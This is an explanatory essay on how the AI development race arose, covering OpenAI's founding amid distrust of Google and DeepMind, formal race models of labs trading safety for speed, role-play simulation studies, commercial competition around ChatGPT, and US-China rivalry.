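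Alexander's argument assumes that AI will go very quickly from well below human intelligence to far above it, a "hard takeoff", and that such an AI would be hard to control. He conceded that if AI instead improves slowly and stays controllable, openness could stop its owner from gaining too much power. Altman had made a similar case in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, arguing that many AIs could contain an occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

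In 2015, Alexander thought this benefit did not justify the risk. He has since taken the worry about power more seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he suggests that AI models anyone can download could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", though he also warns that criminals could use them.

Musk forwarded Hassabis's email to his co-founders within minutes, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. But as OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and OpenAI did not have to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for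 the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered the email with "Yup."

Sutskever's reply answers part of the objection, since the research of 2016 was probably too far from AGI to be very dangerous. But his plan works only if OpenAI can tell when AGI is close, which would be difficult in a hard takeoff because it would come with little warning. The plan also weakens the reason for preferring OpenAI to Google. If OpenAI stops sharing its science as AGI approaches, a small group will control the most powerful AI after all, and the public will have to trust that group to share the benefits.

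Hassabis had a stake in the debate over openness. According to Digitpatrox, Brockman told Musk a few months later that Google's policy staff were afraid OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI". Openness also helped OpenAI recruit researchers whom Hassabis wanted to keep. But people without his interests were worried too. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that the AI safety community itself disagreed about how open research should be.

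This exchange is weak evidence that competition was already making the founders less careful. They accepted that openness could become dangerous and kept it partly because it helped them hire. But Sutskever expected the danger to come later and intended to make OpenAI less open before then.

Altman later saw a different competitive use for openness. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small language model before Stability AI or someone else did. He said this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email that Willison (2026) reproduces.

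### Other motives and the public announcement

The founders also had motives that did not depend on fear of Google. Altman wanted to create the first general AI, and Brockman hoped to build a leading research institution. Such ambition can make people hurry regardless of what they think of their rivals. Ambition explains less well why Sutskever left Google, which had far more computing power, although he could direct the research at OpenAI. Money mattered as well, since Altman's first email promised the researchers a share in any success. But Zaremba probably gave up a lot of money by choosing OpenAI over Facebook, so pay is unlikely to have been his main reason.

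Altman and Musk sincerely wanted to spread AI's benefits. Altman wrote privately of "individual empowerment", and Musk wanted AI to be "freely available to all". This wish is hard to separate from distrust, because wanting everyone to have AI implies not wanting Google alone to have it. But someone could want AI to be widely shared without fearing Hassabis in particular, and would have had the same reason to oppose a monopoly by Facebook.

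The public announcement was much gentler than the emails. OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and did not mention Google or DeepMind. It came closest when it called for a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interests. Knight (2024), writing about the emails that OpenAI released that year, observed that the founders spent more time on their fears of Google and other rich companies than on their excitement about AGI.

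Recruitment explains much of the difference. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to talk about humanity, rather than any one company, winning, because he thought this would appeal to researchers. Several of the people they hoped to hire worked for Google or DeepMind and might have disliked reading that their employer was a threat to the world.

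The founders were partly open about their opposition to Google. Altman told Levy that everyone would be able to use OpenAI's technology, "instead of useable by, say, just Google". The founders kept their urgency and Musk's suspicion of Hassabis private.

They were less candid about openness. Altman also told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Yet three weeks before the launch he had told Musk that the board would have to consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The original announcement included a hint of this limit. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day, reproduces the original text, in which OpenAI hoped to see AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible". By March 2016 Brockman was ready to tell a WIRED fact-checker that it might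 be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

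## How distrust can turn competition into a race

OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, but fear of a rival does not necessarily make a laboratory less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out mathematically when enmity between teams leads them to take fewer precautions. Their report came out two years before OpenAI was founded, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version of it in 2016.

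### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner then builds a safe AI with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

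Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader has chosen a safety level s, and the follower must decide whether to cut its own precautions enough to overtake.

If the follower lets the leader win, the AI will be safe with probability s. The follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so it can expect s(1 − e). To win, it has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its AI will then be safe with a probability of almost s − D, and it values that outcome at 1. The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader if

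s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader would like to be completely safe, but if it chooses a safety level above D/e, the follower undercuts it. The leader then drops a few precautions to get back in front, and the follower undercuts it again, until the leader's safety has fallen to D/e. At that point the follower would rather lose than take the extra risk. The leader's safety is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams that know each other's capabilities.

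If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster. The three cases differ only in the follower's attitude to losing, not in the technology or the size of the lead.

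In Armstrong and colleagues' model, distrust on one side can be enough to make both sides less careful. They give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. If the follower's enmity were 1, it would be willing to drop every precaution to win, and even a leader with no enmity would have to cut its own precautions. The leader would rather win with a safety level of 0.3 than let the follower win with none.

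### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when nobody can say in advance how far apart the teams will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low µ means that a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

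| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams that know everything, halving enmity to 0.5 reduces it from 42% to 23%.

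More surprisingly, knowing a rival's progress can give a team more reason to cut corners on safety. Two teams that know they are nearly tied have a strong reason to do so, because a small reduction in safety will decide the race. If they don't know where they stand, the same reduction will probably make no difference to who wins, but it will make the winner's AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. OpenAI's founders were in a similar position in early 2016, when Sutskever told Musk that the field still lacked key ideas. If the model is right, their distrust was less dangerous then than it would be once laboratories could measure how close they were to each other.

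### Fear of dictatorship and fear of carelessness

The fear that a rival would misuse AGI and the fear that it would build AGI carelessly have different effects in the model.

Someone who expects a rival to use AGI to become a dictator has high enmity towards that rival, and will dread its victory even if the AI works as intended. Musk thought DeepMind wanted to rule the world, so his enmity towards it was presumably close to 1.

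A follower that fears only the leader's carelessness has no reason to cut corners. To overtake a careless leader, it would have to be even more careless, and a team with enmity 0 would rather let the leader win. But a leader that expects a follower to be careless may have to give up some precautions to stay ahead. OpenAI's founders believed they were far behind DeepMind, so the only kind of distrust that could make them reckless was the fear of dictatorship. That fear dominates their early emails.

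*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that developers who fall behind are more likely to neglect safety. Such an experiment can show how people behave in a simplified race, but the players don't face the consequences of a real disaster.

The model differs from OpenAI's early years in one important respect. Teams in the model can get ahead only by skipping precautions, because their capability is fixed. In 2016 neither laboratory had an AI system dangerous enough for precautions to slow its work much. Musk's fear of DeepMind led him to demand higher salaries and faster work, which raise capability. The model is a better guide to how such fear might affect laboratories later, when careful testing could cause a laboratory to lose its lead.

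### What the model leaves out

The number of teams in the model is fixed, whereas OpenAI chose to join the race. The model can still show why OpenAI's founders and an outsider might have judged that decision differently. If DeepMind had been the only team, it would have had no reason to take any risk, so its safety level would have been 1. A founder with enmity 1 would have valued even a safe win by DeepMind at 0, and so had nothing to lose by entering, however dangerous the resulting race. Someone who did not mind which laboratory won would have seen the chance of disaster rise from zero to, say, 42%. In practice, DeepMind might have made mistakes even without a competitor.

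In the model, the teams also cannot talk to each other. This omission matters because Hassabis and OpenAI's founders did. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.3 and the follower can expect 0. Both would do better in a joint project that took every precaution, provided that the leader valued a shared AI at more than 0.3 and the follower valued it at more than 0. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend that teams build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to take more precautions than they would take alone. They add that keeping capabilities secret can reduce the danger in their model but can also make it harder to build trust.

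Nobody in the model earns any money before the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds a profit at every step and a much larger final prize. Players can follow safety procedures, which cost money and time, or ignore them and move faster. Players who ignore them risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and they may also be caught. Some players follow the procedures at first and then copy their opponent's last move.

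If the finish is far away, the steady profits matter more than the prize, and players mostly behave safely. If the finish is near, the prize matters more, and the result depends on how likely a setback is. When unsafe players move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, players behave safely if the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone behaved safely, but most ignore safety procedures. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that ignoring the procedures is best for the players as a group. They count only the players' own payoffs, so this finding would not justify a risk to people outside the race.

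These players feel no enmity and care who wins only because of the money, but a large enough prize still makes them careless when everyone would be better off with more care. This supports the commercial explanation of the race, because it means unsafe competition is not by itself evidence of distrust. It also suggests that if investors begin to think AGI is ten years away instead of fifty, the prize will weigh more heavily against ordinary profits, even if the laboratories' opinions of each other stay the same.

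Finally, the model leaves out error. Its teams all know how hostile their rivals are, and even when they don't know each other's capabilities, they know the range from which these come. A real laboratory has to guess. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3 but believes its lead is only 0.1. It will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. Musk's advice to overestimate competitors would lead to this kind of mistake. Laboratories may also misjudge the risk itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

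### Would each side go slowly if the other did?

Whether reassurance could stop a race depends on what each laboratory would do if it were sure that the other would go slowly.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side would rather go slowly if the other did too, and races only because it can't be sure of that. Distrust matters much more in an assurance game, where it can be the only thing that stops both sides from slowing down.

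Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write mainly about the United States and China, but their argument also applies to laboratories. They begin with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, which they think advocates of racing have in mind. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because haste makes catastrophes more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because the first to build AGI may not get far enough ahead to dominate the others. The table shows one side's payoffs, with invented numbers for an assurance game in the last column.

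| | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The revised payoffs lie on the border between the two games. If a side is certain its rival will go slowly, it gets 3 whether it races or not. If it has any doubt, racing is better. Reassurance would therefore have to be perfect, which it never is. In the last column, by contrast, a side should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

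Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the order of the numbers in their table matters much more than the exact values, but they acknowledge that a catastrophe such as human extinction could be far worse than a rival's victory. If so, going slowly would look better than the table suggests. They also argue that racing can be self-fulfilling. A side that races because it expects its rival to race may falsely convince the rival that neither side could ever have held back.

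Some authors conclude that competition is a prisoner's dilemma because of what they assume the competitors want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that cares only about this quantity will want more capability whatever its opponent does. But the measure leaves out the risk of a catastrophe, so it cannot show how a country that feared one would behave.

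*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose strategic situation depends on the level of danger. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they do not race all the way, and a firm that is ahead will pause to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in an assurance game.

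These firms care only about profit, so they tolerate a lot of risk. Suppose full-speed development by both firms would make their profits grow by 20 percentage points a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety research would reduce that growth by 10 points. If the risk does not depend on how far they are ahead of safety research, both firms do better by slowing down only if racing carries at least about a 10% risk of disaster each year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to slow down.

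They also find that it is harder for firms to hold back if they can hide their most capable systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that keep watching each other can also use this information to check that the rival is still holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

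A laboratory's decision to race is therefore poor evidence of which game it is in, because an anxious laboratory would also race in an assurance game. Better evidence comes from times when the laboratory had good reason to believe that its rivals had slowed down or fallen far behind. A laboratory that then tested its systems more carefully was probably in an assurance game, while one that sped up to extend its lead was probably in a prisoner's dilemma.

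Agreements can provide similar evidence about which game the laboratories are in. In an assurance game, inspections that prove the rival has slowed down are enough to sustain an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, laboratories would cheat even after such proof unless they faced a penalty for it. Public support for slowing down reveals little about which game it is, since in both games each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed a call to slow AI development in September 2026, and all three could have been sincere in either game.

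### Simulated races

Role-playing games let people act out races like the one between OpenAI and DeepMind, which can't be rerun with more trust between the companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form two government teams and two technology company teams, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, the teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and they may keep some moves secret. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, the most advanced kind in the game, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

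In the games, the companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team that was about to deploy its most advanced AI the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Games often ended better when players paused development before they reached AGI, which gave them time to check that their systems were safe.

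Many of the players knew the risks, so ignorance of the danger is unlikely to explain why they raced. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

But the designers built a race into the game. They set formal conditions for winning and made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. After an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which may give players the idea of cheating. Players also know that a disaster in the game will not kill anyone.

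The evidence for these patterns comes mostly from the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the study. Each listed what they had noticed, and the three then grouped their observations in a session led by a fourth author. They had written reports for only 17 of the games. They acknowledge that they influenced one another and that their players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America.

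The study shows that people who understand the dangers of a race can still find it hard to stop, which makes it plausible that the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind would too. The study is much weaker evidence about the role of distrust. A team that secretly broke an agreement may have wanted to win even if everyone else complied, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or it may have expected the others to cheat, as in an assurance game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what the teams did but not which reason they had.

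## The case that commerce would have produced the race anyway

A large enough prize can make competitors careless even if they bear each other no ill will. By the end of 2012, three years before OpenAI existed, several of the world's richest companies thought they saw such a prize and were bidding against one another for researchers who could make neural networks work. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. According to the commercial explanation, this contest would have grown into a race whatever Musk thought of Hassabis, because better AI meant better products and no large company could leave those to its rivals.

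### AlexNet and the auction

In September 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Until then, most specialists in computer vision had worked out by hand which features of an image a program should look for, and few believed a program could learn this from the photographs alone.

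AlexNet's basic design was more than twenty years old. Hinton's students made their network much bigger than earlier ones and showed it 1.2 million labelled photographs. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, for five or six days, on two graphics cards that had sold for $500 each. Any company could draw the lesson that more data and more computing power would improve a method everyone in the field already knew. A group in Switzerland had won four other image contests with a somewhat similar network in the previous sixteen months, so the lesson did not depend on one team.

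According to Metz and colleagues, the Chinese internet company Baidu quickly offered Hinton and his students $12 million to work in Beijing. Hinton declined, but the offer made him realise he had no idea what the three of them were worth. They formed a company that had little besides their skills and the code for AlexNet, and put it up for auction.

Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft gave up when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and gave up again. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction because he wanted to work for Google. The bids were still rising, so the three researchers might have been paid a good deal more. Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines* gives the same price, but it summarises an interview with Cade Metz, one of the Times reporters who wrote the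 first account, so it is not independent confirmation. The Times reporters did have documents from the auction.

The auction is some of the best evidence for the commercial explanation. It took place about a year before Musk learned that Google was buying DeepMind, and more than two years before Altman wrote to Musk about Google. Metz and colleagues do not suggest that Google, Microsoft or Baidu bid in order to keep neural networks away from someone dangerous. Baidu made the first offer and was Google's last rival, and Hinton let it bid on the same terms as the American companies. DeepMind was the only bidder whose founders had set out to build AGI, and it could not keep up with the other bids. By the time Hassabis decided soon afterwards that he would have to sell, he had seen how little an independent laboratory could afford.

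But an auction is only a competition. Nobody had to skip a safety test to offer Hinton another million dollars.

### The market for researchers

Other companies soon hired the rest of Hinton's circle. According to The Conversation, Yann LeCun went to lead AI research at Facebook, Andrew Ng went to Baidu, and Nando de Freitas joined DeepMind. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) described Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as "racing" to expand in AI. It cited an estimate that technology giants had spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. OpenAI launched twenty days before the end of 2015, so hardly any of that spending can have been a response to it.

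In a February 2016 email in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman told Musk that Facebook was paying Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI hoped to recruit, $800,000 a year, much of it in stock. That was slightly more than Google was paying Goodfellow. OpenAI was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, although Brockman thought the bonus might grow to about $750,000 over eight years if they took it in Y Combinator stock.

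Tulloch's and Goodfellow's existing pay is better evidence than the offers. A company might raise an offer to keep someone away from OpenAI, but both had reached that pay before they accepted anything from OpenAI. The email also mentions interns, whom OpenAI paid $9,000 a month. Facebook paid the same and added free housing, and Google paid about $11,000. Brockman suspected that OpenAI had lost a candidate over the difference. Presumably no one at Google or Facebook expected an intern to determine who controlled AGI, so at least this part of the market was ordinary competition for staff.

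Money was not researchers' only consideration, however. Hinton stopped an auction while the bids were still rising, and Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" to OpenAI although he worried about the pay cut. The same seems to be true today, even though pay is far higher and thezvi's *AI #122* mentions "$100 million signing bonuses". Woo's *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction* reports that scarce researchers still weigh more than the size of the offer. The commercial explanation accounts for the high bids better than it accounts for the people who turned them down, and OpenAI could not have started without such people.

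### Why computing power favoured rich companies

AlexNet needed about $1,000 worth of graphics cards. But if more compute reliably makes a better system, companies can buy capability, and a clever professor with two cards will soon fall behind. In early 2016 Sutskever still thought top people mattered more than massive clusters. As the balance shifted towards compute, companies that already owned data centres gained an advantage.

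Large companies could also gain more from the same system, because they could put it into products that many people already used. In a hypothetical example, a system costs $100 million to train and raises the revenue of any business that uses it by 1%. A company with revenue of $100 billion gains $1 billion a year and recovers the training cost in about five weeks, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million gains only $100,000 a year. The start-up would go bankrupt unless investors or donors paid for the training in the hope of something much bigger later.

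OpenAI ran into this problem early. In September 2016, nine months after the launch, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of compute for $10 million. OpenAI's founders, who had started the laboratory because they feared one technology giant, were already seeking help from another. By October 2024, when Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize, only a handful of corporations had the resources to build the most powerful systems, according to ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*.

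Wealth explains who could compete, but it is a weaker explanation of why they hurried. A rich company that is ahead can wait, as Google did for several years.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

Some people date the real race from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then Google had most of what it needed to build such a product. In 2017 its researchers had published the transformer, the neural network design that ChatGPT and its rivals depend on. Google also had its own chatbot, LaMDA. In the summer of 2022 a Google engineer wrongly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, but Grant and Metz, who reported on Google's reaction to ChatGPT for the New York Times that December, thought it could rival ChatGPT.

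Google's caution made business sense. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Chatbots also invented facts and could produce hate speech, which might turn the public against a brand that Google had spent decades building. In April 2016 Musk had already cited a recent Microsoft chatbot as an example of how quickly AI "can turn incredibly negative". Metz later added in the Wharton interview that Google had split its researchers among overlapping projects, whereas OpenAI had concentrated on one bet.

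ChatGPT was so popular that Google's managers declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, disrupted the work of numerous groups to respond to it. Grant and Metz report that Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. According to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, the company also asked Page and Brin to help. Musk says he backed OpenAI because of Page, and OpenAI's chatbot had now brought Page back into Google's discussions of AI.

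Google also set up a fast-track review to get products out sooner, according to *Why They're Worried*, an MIT student paper (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). Shorter reviews and reassigned safety staff are much better evidence of a race than any of the bids for Hinton's company, because they suggest Google was giving up some caution to catch a rival. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" when he launched a version of the Bing search engine that ran on OpenAI's technology.

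Google unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, about two months after ChatGPT. The commentator Bouchard calls the launch rushed, and Metz and colleagues write that people widely thought Google had already lost. Three months after ChatGPT's release, Google's shares were down 11%, though ChatGPT may not have been the cause. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, which it had kept separate for nine years, and put Hassabis in charge of both. OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop Google and Hassabis from dominating AI, but their chatbot's success probably helped give Hassabis a larger laboratory.

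On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers to humanity, published an open letter that described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and called for a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories and heard back from 37. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year at OpenAI, told them that "this is all happening because of competition", and said the incentives included power as well as money. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought the companies feared that the winner would take everything. He doubted they would pause, partly because none trusted the others to do the same.

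The distrust Kuipers describes differs from what Musk felt towards DeepMind. A company can be sure that its rival will keep going without thinking it wicked or careless. Ordinary businesses distrust each other in this way all the time, so Kuipers's remark fits the commercial explanation. The interviews are only modest evidence, though, because Struckman and Kupiec spoke to people who had signed a letter against the race, most of whom were outside the companies.

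Three years later the two companies had changed places. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a code red of his own. He postponed other projects, including OpenAI's plans for advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Goldman writes that OpenAI was under pressure because it was spending heavily, hoped to raise another $100 billion and had to keep its subscription revenue growing. Although OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit that meant to put humanity first, it reacted to a successful rival much as Google, a profitable company with a search business to defend, had done. One would expect this if commercial pressure matters more than how a laboratory began.

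### The origins of ChatGPT

Altman proposed OpenAI because he wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AI first, and OpenAI went on to build ChatGPT. So even if the commercial race began when ChatGPT provoked the code red, fear of Google helped to start it.

A defender of the commercial explanation can answer that OpenAI's motives had changed by 2022. It had a for-profit arm and money from Microsoft, and Altman already wanted to beat Stability AI to a release. These motives may well explain why OpenAI hurried to release products. But without the fear of Google, OpenAI might not have been founded. To show that the fear made no difference, one would have to show that somebody else would have released a similar product at about the same time.

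### Who else could have released it, and when?

Google is the company that would most plausibly have started the race without OpenAI. In autumn 2025 Pichai credited OpenAI with being first but said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. If he is right, OpenAI brought the chatbot boom forward by less than a year.

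There are good reasons to doubt Pichai. He was speaking three years later about a race in which his company had been embarrassed, and "a few months" makes the embarrassment look small. The problems he mentioned also lasted longer than that. Goldman notes that they persisted after Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023, when the company had to apologise for inaccurate images, and that its AI search summaries became notorious for telling users to eat glue and rocks. If Google had waited for a reliable chatbot, it would have waited more than a year. As long as no one else offered one, Google would still have had its advertising revenue to protect.

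Pichai's estimate also fits badly with what Google did. Google unveiled Bard about two months after ChatGPT's release. If it had already been planning to launch within a few months, the code red barely changed the date, and it is hard to see why managers would have pulled teams off other work for so little gain. Either the panic mostly affected how much risk Google would accept, or the launch would have come much later than Pichai says.

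Microsoft had the money and the data centres, and it stood to gain from anything that weakened Google's search business. But by October 2022 it was adding OpenAI's technology to Bing, which suggests it had nothing as good of its own. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, who no longer worked there day to day but kept in regular touch with its executives, had doubted that large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text) would work. He said he would believe in them when one could pass an advanced biology test. In August 2022 OpenAI showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. Without OpenAI, people at Microsoft might have stayed sceptical for longer.

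Anthropic's founding is only weak evidence for the commercial explanation. About fifteen people founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, some of them because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial. Without OpenAI, they might never have worked together, or might have kept working for other companies.

A start-up could more plausibly have started the race. Grant and Metz mention Vectara and Neeva, two small companies led by former Google employees, which were already using similar technology to improve search. Google had published the transformer for anyone to use, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, does not regret this, according to *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025). Pichai, quoted by NDTV, compared ChatGPT to YouTube and Instagram, which he said "came out of nowhere" while Google was working on video search and photographs were already popular on Facebook.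 His comparison supports the commercial explanation, since newcomers often beat a large company to a new product without being driven by fear for humanity. But chatbots need far more compute than a photo-sharing app, and a start-up would have had to persuade investors to pay for that compute before ChatGPT had shown that the public wanted a chatbot.

A reasonable guess is that a comparable chatbot would have reached the public one to three years later than ChatGPT did, probably from Google or from someone trying to take its search business. A ten-year delay seems very unlikely because the method was public and Google had a working chatbot. This guess assumes that other companies would have kept making language models larger without OpenAI's example. If they had needed that example as much as Gates apparently did, the delay could have been longer.

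### Cause, pace and participants

Such a delay would not refute the claim that commerce caused the race, if it means only that large companies would eventually have raced to build AI. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu wanted AI researchers before OpenAI existed, and would have wanted customers too. Once any company had shown that a chatbot could draw users away from search, Google would have had the same reason to declare a code red.

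Commerce explains the race's pace less well than its existence. Google's profits gave it a reason to wait until a competitor with less to lose forced it to act. OpenAI did that in 2022, and it had been founded partly out of fear of Google. That fear also strongly influenced who competed. If Altman and Musk had trusted Google, OpenAI would probably not have existed for Anthropic's founders to leave, and the main competitors might have been the companies that had been hiring Hinton and his colleagues.

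Two more years could have mattered for safety, because researchers would have had longer to learn how to control these systems before companies began to hurry. The contest might also have been less hostile, because companies that compete for customers need not fear that a rival will rule the world. But a slower race would have left AI with Google and other large, established companies, which is the outcome OpenAI's founders were trying to avoid.

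## The case that rivalry with China was a cause

In 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded, the Chinese firm Baidu was the last bidder left against Google in the auction of Hinton's company. People who trace the AI race to rivalry between the United States and China think some such race was inevitable, because AI is too important for either country to leave to the other.

### Why a laboratory could not slow down alone

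Those who see rivalry with China as a cause argue that governments want technologies that bring military and economic power, and that AI could bring both. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of how AI came to be framed as a race with China, the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

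Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, gave reasons in *AI Superpowers* (2018) to think China would have entered the contest whatever American laboratories did. He argued that researchers had already made the main breakthrough, and that success now depended on data, engineers and determined entrepreneurs, all of which China had in plenty.

If China will keep developing AI regardless, an American laboratory that slows down just loses its place in the race. Even if all American laboratories slowed down together, they might only hand the lead to China. According to Lawfare, Vice President J.D. Vance has warned that if America paused AI development to work on safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

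Altman's 2015 argument works in much the same way with "China" in place of "Google". According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now say that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Like the original, this version is weakened by the fact that joining a race can make everyone in it less careful. But it is stronger in one respect, because the American government could have imposed the same safety rules on Google and OpenAI, whereas no government can impose rules on both the United States and China.

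Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected AI systems to then speed up AI research, so that a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming military advantage. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could give up part of its lead to spend time on safety. Once the United States was clearly winning, he thought, it could offer to share the benefits with China and not interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

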